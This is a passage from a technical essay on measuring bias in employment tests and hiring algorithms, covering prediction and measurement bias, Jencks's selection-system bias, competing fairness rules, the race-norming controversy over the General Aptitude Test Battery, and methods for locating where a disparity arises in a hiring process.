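For two people with the same score, the first part is equal and the second differs by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 standard deviations. If each standard deviation of ability raises performance by half a standard deviation, people from the lower-scoring group will perform 0.1 standard deviations worse than others with the same score. Their line therefore has a lower intercept, even though the test measures everyone in the same way. Random error can make a fair question look unfair in a DIF analysis in the same way.

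A test maker could remove this difference by adding biased questions. In the example, questions that understate the lower-scoring group's ability by 0.25 standard deviations would bring the lines together, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The test would then satisfy Cleary's definition, even though equally able people from the two groups would get different scores.

This is one reason why Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, think that psychologists should define test bias in terms of measurement. They also object that a prediction study depends on which later result the investigator picks and when, and that the same data can give the opposite answer if the investigator predicts scores from performance instead of performance from scores. In the company's figures, group 2 performs 3 points worse than group 1 at equal scores, which suggests that the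 test is biased in group 2's favor. But among people with a performance rating of 46.5, the average test score is 53.6 in group 1 and 46.4 in group 2, which suggests that the test is biased against group 2. They argue that a causal model determines which comparison to make: ability produces scores, so the investigator should hold ability equal and compare scores.

That is persuasive as a definition of good measurement, but it is less helpful to an employer, who sees scores, not ability, and wants to know how people will perform. A prediction check may also catch a fault that affects all the questions equally, which a DIF analysis can't. The fault will show up as underprediction if it is large enough and the criterion doesn't share it.

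Borsboom and colleagues doubt that unbiased measurement is enough for fairness. In their simulations, two groups one standard deviation apart took an unbiased test, and the top 5 or 25 percent of all test takers were selected. Suitable people from the lower-scoring group were 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to be selected than suitable people from the other group. Selected people from the lower-scoring group were also less likely to be suitable, by as much as 20 points when the test was less reliable. Borsboom and colleagues worry that coworkers who notice more failures in one group may come to treat those failures as a reason for prejudice.

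### One study that ran both checks

Few researchers have applied both checks to the same people. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) did so with SAT data from 176 colleges, making 247 comparisons between black and white students in a single entering class. They assumed that the three SAT sections reflected one underlying ability. Black students scored about 0.35 standard deviations lower in mathematics than white students with the same level of this ability, but there was almost no gap in writing.

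This could mean that the mathematics section is faulty or, as the researchers acknowledge, that the groups differ more in mathematics than in reading. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations because it treats the reading section as unbiased and judges the other two sections against it.

The researchers checked prediction first with ordinary scores and then with a correction for measurement error. The correction reduced the average gap only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17 grade points, which suggests that measurement error explains little of the overprediction. The number of comparisons with significantly different intercepts fell more, from 153 to 114, but the corrected method is less able to detect small differences, so some of the differences that lost significance may still exist.

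### When the two checks disagree

An auditor who finds no fault in the questions but sees that the test overpredicts the lower-scoring group should first work out how much overprediction measurement error would cause. If performance depends only on the ability that the test measures, the expected gap is

(slope ÷ reliability) × (1 − reliability) × d

with the slope and the gap in performance both in standard deviations. For the Employment Service's battery, a slope of 0.19, a d of 1 and a reliability of 0.8 give 0.24 × 0.2 × 1, or about 0.05. The median gap in intercepts was nearly five times as large. Reliability would have to be about 0.45 to explain all of it. It can be lower among people who have applied for the same job than in the general population, because they are more alike, but that is a big drop. The auditor should use a figure for the actual applicants. If the observed gap is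 close to the expected one, it is no evidence of a fault in the test. If it is much larger, the likelier causes are a biased criterion, unequal selection or something that affects performance and is missing from the equation.

Underprediction of the lower-scoring group's performance is more worrying, because measurement error tends to cause overprediction. The auditor should suspect that the test understates the group's ability as a whole, or that the group has strengths the test doesn't measure. Uneven selection could also be the cause, as in the interview example.

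The results can also disagree in the opposite way, when some questions are unfair to group 2 but the regression lines coincide. This doesn't show that the test is fair, because the unfair questions may be offsetting the effect of measurement error. A person from group 2 still gets a lower score than an equally able person from group 1, so the company should fix the questions. Some overprediction will probably appear afterwards, and the auditor should warn the company so that nobody mistakes it for a new fault.

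Using each person's group in the prediction would remove the overprediction, but in American hiring it would run into the ban on separate pass marks by race or sex. A more reliable test reduces the conflict without using group membership. In the example, raising reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the difference in ability at equal scores from 0.2 to 0.1. Most wrong decisions concern people close to the pass mark, so Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving anyone whose first score falls near it extra questions of about that difficulty.

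## Measuring selection-system bias

A test can pass every check described so far and still have what Jencks calls selection-system bias, keeping out more good workers from one group than from another. If the test measures only the part of good work on which a group is furthest behind, an employer who hires by test score will hire fewer members of that group than an employer who could watch everybody work.

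### Jencks's 600 applicants

Jencks and Phillips explain how Jencks measured selection-system bias. Suppose a company has 600 applicants for 100 jobs, half of them black and half white, and the gap in job performance between the two groups is 0.4 standard deviations. If the company takes everyone on temporarily and keeps the 100 who do best, about 36 of them will be black. If it hires the 100 with the highest test scores instead, about 13 will be black. Jencks treats the first number as fair, so by his measure black applicants lose about 23 jobs when the company selects by test score.

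These numbers are easy to check with two normal curves of equal width. Put the white average at d/2 and the black average at −d/2, and look for the cutoff c that fills the jobs:

300 × [1 − Φ(c − d/2)] + 300 × [1 − Φ(c + d/2)] = 100

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x, and the second term is the number of black people hired. A gap of 0.4 gives 35, which is close enough to 36. But a gap of 1, the traditional figure for tests, gives 17, and the gap has to be about 1.16 to give 13.

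Unequal spreads could also explain the difference. If black applicants' scores are nine-tenths as spread out as white applicants' scores, a gap of one white standard deviation gives 13. That was the median ratio of spreads in 72 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, according to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. So the shortfall is between 18 and 23 jobs, and an investigator should report each group's spread as well as the gap.

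The yardstick doesn't require equal hiring rates. Keeping 36 black and 64 white workers means hiring 12 percent of the black group and 21 percent of the white group. The ratio of those rates is 0.56, which itself fails the four-fifths rule.

The shortfall also depends on how selective the employer is. With equal spreads and 300 jobs, the company would hire 93 black applicants by score and 126 by performance. With only 20 jobs, it would hire fewer than 2 by score and about 6 by performance.

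### Why an accurate test falls short

For a test without prediction bias, the performance gap is r times the score gap. In other words,

score gap = performance gap ÷ r

With a performance gap of 0.4 and r = 0.4, the score gap is 1. Because r is below 1 for any real test, the score gap is wider than the performance gap.

In this example, scores account for 16 percent of the variation in performance within each group. The other 84 percent comes from things the test doesn't measure, perhaps patience or punctuality. Among people with the same score, the groups are equal on average in these other things. An employer who ranks people by score counts only the part on which the groups differ. Jencks thinks this penalizes black applicants because social scientists happen to have unusually good measures of a trait on which black applicants are unusually disadvantaged.

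If a machine-learning model predicts performance without prediction bias, its score gap, in standard deviations of the score, will also be wider than the performance gap. More training data might raise r and narrow the difference between the two gaps, but can't remove it while predictions are imperfect and the groups differ in performance.

### Four rules for the size of a score gap

Richard Darlington compared several definitions of fairness in 1971 by writing each as a rule for the correlation between group and score. Hutchinson and Mitchell reproduce his formulas, which are equivalent to sufficiency, separation and independence when the variables are normally distributed. The formulas are simpler when written as gaps between two groups with the same r.

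The table applies them to Jencks's 600 applicants, with a performance gap of 0.4 and r = 0.4. The "best performers" are the 100 applicants who would perform best on the job. The last column gives the average performance of those hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

| Rule | Score gap allowed | Black people hired | Best white performers hired | Best black performers hired | Average performance |
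|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.4 ÷ r = 1.0 | 17 | 48% | 16% | 0.67 |
| Thorndike's | 0.4 | 35 | 40% | 29% | 0.65 |
| Separation | 0.4 × r = 0.16 | 44 | 35% | 34% | 0.62 |
| Independence | 0 | 50 | 32% | 37% | 0.60 |

Under Robert Thorndike's rule, an employer should select from each group in proportion to the share of the group that could succeed. In symbols, P(selected | A) ÷ P(successful | A) must be the same for every group. The original hiring test fails this rule because the ratio is 1 in group 1, where 60 people passed and 60 could do the job well, but 0.5 in group 2, where 20 passed and 40 could do it well. Jencks's yardstick is the version of this rule in which the number of jobs equals the number of people who count as successful. Jones had proposed that version in 1973, requiring each group to make up the same share of the top n people by score as of the top n by performance.

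Darlington noticed that sufficiency has the odd effect of allowing a wider score gap the worse a test predicts. If r were 0.2, a test with a score gap of 2 would count as unbiased, and an employer using it would hire almost no black applicants. Separation allows a narrower gap the worse a test predicts, and would allow this test a gap of only 0.08. Thorndike's rule falls between the two, since 0.4 is the geometric mean of 1.0 and 0.16. Darlington doubted that this compromise would settle the argument and warned that it "may end up satisfying nobody".

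### Equal chances for equal performers

Jencks and Phillips state the principle that black and white people who could do a job equally well must have an equal chance of getting it. This principle is separation, or something close to it. But Jencks measures the shortfall in black hiring by Thorndike's rule, which is less demanding. An employer could satisfy that rule by hiring exactly 35 black applicants and still give the best white performers a 40 percent chance of a job and the best black performers 29 percent. Someone who accepts the principle should therefore treat Jencks's shortfall of 18 to 23 jobs as a low estimate, since the shortfall under separation is 27.

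Nancy Cole's rule, now known as equal opportunity, gives applicants who could meet a fixed standard of success the same chance of selection, whatever their group. Cole's example in *Bias in Selection* has 100 minority applicants, 400 majority applicants and 100 places. The groups are one standard deviation apart on the test and share one regression line, and 31 percent of minority applicants and half of majority applicants could succeed. Choosing the applicants with the highest predicted performance admits 4 or 5 minority applicants. Thorndike's rule admits 13. Cole's admits 16 and gives every potentially successful applicant, in either group, a 32 percent chance of admission.

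Cole argued that an institution should bear the consequences of its own poor predictions. If its test works badly for one group, choosing the applicants with the highest predicted performance usually admits fewer of that group's strong candidates, through no fault of their own. Cole's rule requires the institution to admit more people from the group until it finds a better test. In her five cases, this lowered the overall success rate of those selected only modestly. The largest drop, compared with a rule that favors the institution, was from 88 to 81 percent.

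Cole's rule and separation differ slightly when performance is a matter of degree. In the table, the best white performers have a 35 percent chance of selection under separation and the best black performers 34 percent, although people with exactly equal performance have equal chances. Borsboom and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose a test wrongly rejects 16 percent of barely suitable applicants and 2 percent of very able ones, whatever their group. If 80 percent of one group's suitable applicants are barely suitable and 20 percent are very able, and the other group has the reverse split, the test wrongly rejects 13 percent of the first group's suitable applicants and 5 percent of the second's. In Jencks's example, the score gap would have to be about 0.13 instead of 0.16 to satisfy Cole's rule exactly.

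Under the Uniform Guidelines, the federal rules that contain the four-fifths rule, a procedure may be unfair when one group usually scores lower and the difference doesn't show up in a measure of job performance. This definition is easy to apply when the groups perform equally well. It is much less clear when the score gap is 1 and the performance gap is 0.4, because the difference shows up only in part. Such a test would pass Cleary's rule but fail Thorndike's.

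In *Melendez v. Illinois Bell*, a federal court ruled that an ability test developed by AT&T was invalid and discriminatory when used in hiring Latinos. Bryant and Siegel (2010), in *Junk Science, Test Validity, and the Uniform Guidelines for Personnel Selection Procedures*, accuse the defense of exploiting language in the Uniform Guidelines to make spurious statistical arguments.

### Measuring the shortfall for an algorithm

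An employer with a screening program can measure the shortfall directly if it is willing to hire some people without using the program's scores:

1. Decide what counts as good performance and what share of applicants the company normally hires.
2. Score all the applicants, hire a random sample of them regardless of score, and record how they perform.
3. Rank the sample by score and count how many people from group 2 are in the top share.
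4. Rank the same people by performance and count again. The second count minus the first is the shortfall.
5. Draw a new sample of the same size from the people in the study, allowing repeats, and recalculate the shortfall. Do this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval.
6. Repeat the analysis for a few higher and lower hiring rates, and report the program's validity and the share of each group's good performers that it would select.

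The last step matters because a lottery would pass. It has no score gap and no shortfall, but it also predicts nothing.

Small samples give very uncertain estimates. Suppose the employer observes a performance gap of 0.4 among 100 people from each group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.12 to 0.68. For Jencks's 100 jobs, the number of black people hired on performance could then be anywhere from 26 to 45. With 1,000 people from each group, the range is 32 to 38.

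Many employers will have performance data only for people they hired. They can still estimate the performance gap among applicants from the regression lines in the last section:

performance gap = (group 2's slope × score gap) + difference between the lines at group 1's average score

For the General Aptitude Test Battery, the National Academies' figures give about (0.15 × 0.9) + 0.20, or a third of a standard deviation, which is not far from Jencks's 0.4. This assumes that the lines also hold for people who were not hired.

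Faults in the performance measure can make selection-system bias look larger or smaller than it is. Random noise in supervisors' ratings makes the groups look more alike than they are, which exaggerates the shortfall. If half of the variance in ratings within each group is noise, an observed gap of 0.4 corresponds to a real gap of 0.57, and the yardstick drops from 35 black workers to about 30. Prejudiced ratings widen the apparent performance gap, which lowers the yardstick and can hide the bias altogether.

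### The General Aptitude Test Battery

The longest public argument about selection-system bias concerned the General Aptitude Test Battery. By 1980, the United States Employment Service had concluded that the battery was useful for nearly all jobs and not biased against black or Hispanic applicants. But on average, black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. The service feared that employers would avoid the test because it would reduce minority hiring so much.

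It therefore converted each person's score to a percentile within one of three groups: black, Hispanic and "other". According to Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, a raw score of 300 for certain skilled jobs put a black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Local offices then referred applicants in order of these percentiles. Applicants did not know about the adjustment, and few employers understood it.

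The Justice Department threatened to sue for reverse discrimination. In 1986 the two agencies agreed that the service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had examined it. In its 1989 report, the committee estimated that the battery's validity averaged 0.3 and was between 0.2 and 0.4 for most jobs. Although the battery didn't generally underpredict black workers' performance, the committee recommended that the service keep adjusting scores.

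Its reasons appear in the results for 91 white and 45 black carpenters, whom supervisors had rated as good or poor:

| | White, failed test | White, passed test | Black, failed test | Black, passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good worker | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor worker | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

Among carpenters who passed the test, 87 percent of white carpenters and 62 percent of black carpenters were good workers, so by this comparison the test favored black carpenters. But the test failed half of the good black carpenters and only 15 percent of the good white ones. The committee thought the second comparison mattered more. It stressed that the test failed good workers among low scorers of every race, but concluded that a test's weaknesses should not do the most harm to groups already burdened by past and present discrimination.

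The committee compared several ways of choosing whom to refer. It assumed a validity of 0.2, a score gap of 0.9 and an applicant pool that was 30 percent minority. These are its results when the service refers 20 percent of majority applicants:

| Rule | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted scores | 4% | 0.22 |
| Percentiles within each group | 20% | 0.20 |
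| Performance-based adjustment | 19% | 0.20 |

The performance-based adjustment applies separation. If the score gap is m and the test has no prediction bias, the performance gap is rm, and under separation the score gap can be only r²m. The service must add the rest, (1 − r²)m, to each minority score. With r = 0.3 and m = 1, that is 0.91, almost the same as removing the whole gap. Thorndike's rule would add only (1 − r)m, or 0.7.

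When the committee assumed instead that the battery somewhat overpredicts black workers' performance, the adjustments lowered the correlation by about 20 percent instead of 10. The committee considered a small loss trivial when an employer hires one applicant in three, but not when there are 10 or 20 good candidates for every job.

It also proposed a compromise in which the service would refer everyone who qualified on either the adjusted or the unadjusted score, so that nobody lost a referral because of the adjustment. Employers would see each person's chance of performing above average. With a validity of 0.3, someone at the 16th percentile on the test has a 38 percent chance and someone at the 84th has a 62 percent chance, a much smaller gap than the one between their percentiles.

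According to Gottfredson, staff at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission used the committee's reasoning to threaten several large companies with lawsuits unless they adjusted test scores. The committee's definition of fairness also entered the record of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. When this became public, the sponsors of the 1991 bill accepted a ban on adjusting scores by race, sex or ethnicity, and the ban became law.

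### Objections to adjusting scores

Gottfredson calculated the effect of using the committee's rule to raise the black carpenters' scores. The number of good black carpenters who failed the test would fall from 8 to 2, but the number of poor ones who passed would rise from 5 to 17. More than half of the black carpenters who passed would then be poor workers, compared with 13 percent of the white carpenters who passed. Employers might learn to associate being black with doing the job badly.

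The objection is sound, but the carpenters are an extreme case. Supervisors rated 78 percent of the white carpenters as good and only 36 percent of the black ones, which implies a performance gap of over 1.1 standard deviations, almost as wide as the gap on the test. Only two or three more black carpenters would therefore pass under Thorndike's rule, compared with 18 more under Gottfredson's version of the committee's rule. The committee chose a strange example, since it shows little selection-system bias by Jencks's measure.

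In Jencks's more typical example, the harm is smaller but remains. Black workers hired on unadjusted scores would perform 0.08 standard deviations worse on average than the white workers hired with them. Under Thorndike's rule the difference would be 0.27, and with the score gap removed entirely it would be 0.40, which coworkers might notice.

Other critics attacked the logic of the committee's rule. Gottfredson cites two 1976 papers, one by John Hunter and Frank Schmidt and the other by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, as having discredited it long before. Petersen and Novick argued that such rules contradict themselves, because an employer that gives good workers in each group the same chance of being selected will usually not give bad workers in each group the same chance of being rejected, though this seems just as fair. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Petersen and Novick were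 wrong to claim that both can hold only if the groups have equal success rates. The conflict matters more in some cases than in others. When Cole's rule holds exactly in Jencks's example, the company hires about 14 percent of the white applicants outside the top 100 performers and 12 percent of the black ones. Among the carpenters, when the scores are adjusted so that good workers in both groups fail at the same rate, 45 percent of the white workers who do the job poorly pass, compared with 59 percent of the black workers who do.

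Darlington made a causal argument for separation: ability affects test scores, so people with equal ability should have equal scores on average. Hunter and Schmidt objected that investigators compare people with equal later performance, not equal ability, and that college grades can't cause the score on an entrance exam taken years earlier. A defender can answer that ability affects both test scores and later performance, so performance can be used as a measure of ability. But this holds only to the extent that performance reflects ability, and a worker's results also depend on training, equipment and luck.

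Gottfredson also objected that the adjustment doesn't match the harm. The test wrongly rejects low scorers of every race, but the adjustment gives extra points to every black and Hispanic applicant and none to low-scoring white applicants. It most helps the highest-scoring members of each minority, and for each one who gains a job, someone with a higher raw score loses one. The committee's combined referral plan was partly a response to this objection, but it could only widen the pool of candidates, not increase the number of jobs.

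Gottfredson also accused the committee of understating the battery's validity by leaving out a standard correction for the narrow range of scores among people already in a job. Later evidence gives the committee more support on this point. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that psychologists had routinely applied this correction to studies that didn't need it. They estimate the validity of general ability tests at 0.31, and an update in the same paper lowers this to 0.23. The older, widely cited estimate was 0.51. Some psychologists still dispute the revision.

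The remaining disagreement is about values. The committee said that wrongly rejecting a good worker who belongs to a disadvantaged group is especially harmful. Gottfredson replied that the committee had given no weight to the interests of higher-scoring applicants, and that anyone who wants to favor one interest should state that preference in numbers, as Petersen and Novick's expected-utility method requires.

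### What the test replaces

Jencks's measure compares a test with perfect knowledge of how people will perform, which no employer has. An employer that drops a test relies more on something else, such as a manager's impression, which may be no fairer.

The economists David Autor and David Scarborough studied what happened when a national retailer replaced informal hiring with a computerized personality test. The chain's 1,363 stores switched within about a year, so they could compare stores before and after. Minority applicants scored lower on the test, yet testing had no measurable effect on the share of minority workers hired. Employees hired with the test stayed at least 10 percent longer than those hired before it, and the improvement was about as large among minority workers as among others.

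Their explanation is that the test helped managers tell good applicants from bad ones within each group, without lowering their opinion of minority applicants. A score gap reduces minority hiring only if the test puts minority applicants at a greater disadvantage than the method it replaces. An investigator should therefore compare hiring under the test with hiring under the realistic alternative, as well as with Jencks's yardstick.

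This result may not apply to every test. Racial gaps are much smaller on personality tests than on ability tests, so a retailer that introduced an ability test might well have hired fewer minority workers. How long workers stay is also only one part of their job performance.

### Comparing the repairs

The most promising fix is to measure more of what matters on the job. Sackett and colleagues list validity estimates for common selection methods and the gap between white and black people on each. The last column below applies those gaps to Jencks's 600 applicants, where the yardstick is about 35.

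| Method | Validity | Score gap | Black people among 100 hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 | 41 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.54 | 30 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.67 | 26 |
| General ability test | 0.31 (updated: 0.23) | 0.79 | 23 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.10 | 46 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.32 | 38 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions and interviewers follow set rules for scoring. On these estimates, the interview predicts performance better than an ability test does, and its score gap is less than a third as large. But if the real performance gap is 0.4 standard deviations, the interview will overpredict black applicants' performance by about 0.3 standard deviations, so it meets Jencks's criterion but not Cleary's.

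These figures are averages, and individual results vary a lot. Structured interviews had a validity of 0.18 or less in about a tenth of settings. Some of the gaps were measured in people who were not applicants, and Bobko and Roth (2013), in *Reviewing, Categorizing, and Analyzing the Literature on Black-White Mean Differences*, warn that the research is confused about how large the gaps are. Job knowledge tests and work samples make little sense for entry-level jobs that people learn after they start.

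Psychologists call the choice between better prediction and a more diverse workforce the validity-diversity trade-off. In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues use the lower validity estimates to examine combinations of six selection methods. They find that leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity but substantially reduces the disadvantage to black applicants. Psychologists had long thought that leaving them out would make prediction much less accurate. Employers would still have to accept some loss of validity to reach a selection ratio of 0.8.

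Suppose an ability test's scores correlate at 0.2 with those of a structured interview, and an employer weights the two to best predict performance. If the test's validity is 0.23, the updated estimate, adding it raises overall validity only from 0.42 to 0.45 but doubles the gap from 0.23 to 0.47. If the test's validity is 0.31, the earlier estimate, overall validity rises to 0.48 and the gap to 0.57. The case for dropping the test therefore depends partly on its validity, which is still disputed.

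Measuring the same ability more precisely makes the shortfall worse. Raising a test's reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 increases its validity from 0.4 to about 0.42, but it also removes random error that had made the gap between groups look smaller. A gap of 1 becomes 1.06, and the number of black people hired in Jencks's example drops from 17 to 15. To reduce the shortfall, the employer needs better information about the things the test leaves out.

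Adjusting scores is the most direct repair and costs little accuracy, at least on the committee's figures, but American employers can't legally do it by race. After the ban, some psychologists turned to banding, which treats applicants as equal unless their scores differ by more than measurement error could plausibly explain. The width of a band at the usual 5 percent significance level is

1.96 × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

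in standard deviations. For the Wonderlic, a short ability test with a reliability of 0.88, that is 0.96, almost exactly the racial gap on the test. Gottfredson notes that banding removes most of the gap in hiring only if the employer prefers minority applicants within each band and moves the band down as it hires the top scorers. It also treats someone at the 50th percentile as equal to someone near the 84th, although the second person is more likely to do the job well.

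An employer can avoid much of this argument by trying several procedures on the same applicants and calculating the validity and shortfall of each. If one procedure predicts at least as well as the current test and has a smaller shortfall, the employer can switch to it without losing validity. That procedure may also be the less harmful alternative that lets a challenger win an American disparate-impact case.

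## Finding the stage at which a disparity arises

Most employers hire in several stages. They advertise a job, sort the applications, hold interviews and make offers, and some then use records of the people they hired to train the next screening model. A group can fall behind at any of these stages. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes hiring as a cumulative series of small decisions, many of which researchers can't observe. An investigator who can count the people from each group entering and leaving each stage can see where a gap opens, but not what caused it.

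### Dividing a gap between stages

Suppose a company gets 1,000 applications from each of two groups. At each stage, the investigator divides group 2's pass rate by group 1's and takes the natural log of the result.

| Stage | Group 1 passes | Group 2 passes | Ratio | Log of ratio | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screen | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.80 | −0.223 | 81% |
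| Interview | 200 of 500 (40%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | 0.95 | −0.051 | 19% |
| Offer | 100 of 200 (50%) | 76 of 152 (50%) | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 76 of 1,000 (7.6%) | 0.76 | −0.274 | 100% |

Every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but the whole process doesn't, because the ratios multiply to give 0.80 × 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.76. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each stage has a definite share of the total disparity.

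In percentage points, unlike in logs, each stage's share of the gap depends on which stage is equalized first. If the company first equalized the pass rates at the screen, group 2's final rate would rise from 7.6 to 9.5 percent, closing 1.9 points of the 2.4-point gap. If it equalized the interview first, equalizing the screen afterward would close 2.0 points.

Percentage shares are not meaningful when one stage favors group 2 and another harms it. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, the ratio for black candidates was 0.68 at the written test and about 2.5 at promotion. In such cases, the investigator should report the ratio at each stage instead of the shares.

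Each ratio also needs a confidence interval. The standard error of its log is

√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

where p is a group's pass rate and n is the number of its members who entered the stage. In the example, the 95 percent interval is 0.73 to 0.88 for the screen, 0.81 to 1.12 for the interview and 0.57 to 1.01 for the whole process. The company can be fairly sure of a gap at the screen but not of one in the final result, because so few people get that far.

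The method also works for earlier stages if someone can estimate how many qualified people there are. Suppose 10,000 qualified people from each group live nearby. The job advertisement reaches 4,000 people in group 1 and 3,200 in group 2, and a quarter of those reached in each group apply. With the same pass rates as before, the company hires 100 people from group 1 and 61 from group 2. The advertisement and the screen now each account for 45 percent of the gap. The company's own selection rates would still be 10 and 7.6 percent, because they leave out everyone who never applied.

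### When the widest gap isn't the worst fault

Each stage changes the mix of applicants who reach the next one. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants in each group are strong and half are average. The screen passes 300 strong applicants from each group, but 200 average ones from group 1 and only 100 from group 2. At the interview, 60 percent of group 1's candidates are strong, compared with 75 percent of group 2's.

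Interviewers pass half of group 1's strong candidates and a quarter of its average ones. If they passed group 2's strong and average candidates at the same rates, they would pass 175 of its 400 candidates, or 44 percent. They pass 38 percent. The ratio of 0.95 makes the interview look much fairer than it is, because the screen had already removed so many of group 2's average applicants.

If the company treated the groups alike at just one stage, either the screen or the interview, it would hire about 11 more people from group 2. The two faults therefore do roughly equal harm, although the screen accounts for 81 percent of the gap on the log scale.

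The gap at the screen could also be justified if fewer of group 2's applicants hold a license that the job requires, perhaps because the advertisement reached fewer license holders in that group. The investigator should therefore compare people who enter a stage with the same qualifications, as in a DAF analysis. An even better method is to change one stage for a random half of the applicants and leave the process unchanged for the rest.

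Sometimes two people, or a person and a model, judge applicants at the same stage. In *Differential Parity*, Yu, Xi and Shetty test whether the difference between their decisions is unrelated to the applicants' group. If one recruiter rates women one point higher than a colleague does, and men two points lower, that recruiter favors women by three points relative to the colleague. When the recruiters saw different applicants, Yu and colleagues train a model on one recruiter's decisions and use it to compare the two sets. The method can't show which recruiter is right, but it can show whether a gap comes from a hiring model's recommendations or from the person who overrules them.

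### Seven stages in Barcelona

In an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, disparities in the final results differed greatly from those at individual stages. The agency's staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send shortlists to employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022, across seven stages from the employer's request to the final choice.

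Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0 percent of women and 11.9 percent of men, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 0.79 for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 and 1.01 for lower-paid jobs. In real estate and architecture, women were 27 percent of the candidates matched to vacancies but under 15 percent of those shortlisted.

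The gap for candidates from outside the EU widened between stages. The agency shortlisted them at 0.63 times the rate of Spanish candidates and forwarded them to employers at 0.15 times the rate. If both rates are shares of all pairings, the step after shortlisting accounts for about three quarters of the final gap on the log scale. But there were few such candidates, and Galdón-Clavell had no data on their command of Spanish or Catalan.

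Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap for full-time jobs, because the agency's staff chose whom to match with each vacancy. Differences in experience could still explain it, since the data included no qualifications, skills or work history. The audit couldn't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the staff. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared at any stage, although this age group made up 15.6 percent of the city's labor force. The agency may have excluded older candidates, or someone may have dropped their records while preparing the data.

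### Lists of where bias enters

Similar disparities can need different repairs, depending on the stage at which they arose. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give the example of a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds more records of women, and the model improves. A colleague whose hiring model underrates women also adds more records of women, but nothing changes, because the model learned from prejudiced human ratings and the new records contain the same prejudice.

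The final version of their framework, from 2021, lists seven sources of harm in the order in which they arise. The steps of testing follow a similar order. Jencks's five kinds of bias match these stages only loosely, because they describe what is wrong rather than when it went wrong.

| Source of harm in a model | Similar point in testing | Nearest of Jencks's kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Historical: accurate data reflect an unjust world | Unequal schooling before the test | None |
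| Representation: the data include too few people of some kind | Too few questions on part of the subject | Content or selection-system bias |
| Measurement: a feature or label is a poor stand-in for the quality | Giving and scoring the test | Labeling, methodological or content bias |
| Aggregation: one model serves groups that need different ones | One prediction line for everybody | Prediction bias |
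| Learning: the training goal worsens results for some people | The weights given to parts of the test | Prediction or selection-system bias |
| Evaluation: the benchmark data don't resemble the users | Trying out the test on the wrong people | None, but it can conceal all five |
| Deployment: people use the model for something else | Misreading or misusing scores | Labeling or selection-system bias |

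An investigator can use the table to choose a check. If supervisors' ratings are the suspected label, for example, the investigator would compare them with an independent measure before collecting more. Neither list clearly covers people who never hear about the job.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Causal decomposition divides a gap by the causal paths that produce it rather than by stage. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim set out a general version for fairness in 2018. The 10-point gap at the résumé screen illustrates the idea most clearly.

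Suppose 60 percent of group 1's applicants have a degree and 70 percent come from the north of the country, compared with 40 percent and 50 percent of group 2's. A degree adds 20 percentage points to an applicant's chance of passing, coming from the north adds 10 and belonging to group 1 adds 4, in each case with the other two factors held equal.

| Path | Effect | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
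| Group → decision | Direct | 4 points |
| Group → degree → decision | Indirect | 0.20 × 20 = 4 points |
| Group ← region → decision | Spurious | 0.20 × 10 = 2 points |

The direct effect is the part of the gap that remains between people from the same region who match on whether they have a degree. The indirect effect is the part that passes through something group membership influences, which here is education. The spurious effect is the part that group membership doesn't cause. It arises here because region is linked to both group membership and the decision, and it may still be unfair if the decision favors northerners. Whether the indirect effect is a fault depends on whether the job needs a degree.

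The division depends on several assumptions:

- **The arrows are right.** If past housing discrimination drove group 2's families to the south, region is partly a result of race. The 2 points then move from the spurious effect to the indirect one, although no number in the data has changed.
- **No important cause is missing.** If people with degrees also write better applications, the estimate for degrees includes the effect of good writing.
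- **The effects add up.** If a degree raised group 1's chances by 30 points and group 2's by only 10, the indirect effect would be 6 points or 2, depending on whose figure the investigator used.
- **Applying doesn't distort the comparison.** If only exceptionally able people from group 2 apply without a degree, the data on applicants will understate the value of a degree for that group.

The deeper dispute is over whether race can be treated as a cause at all. *Testing discrimination in practice* illustrates it with an experiment by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman, who sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers wore similar clothes and followed a script. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. In effect, the experiment varied race while holding constant traits that depend on it. But if dealers discriminate partly through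 their reactions to dress and manner, equalizing these removes some of the discrimination under study. The researchers did not equalize accents, and one could defend that choice by saying that accent is part of what people understand race to be.

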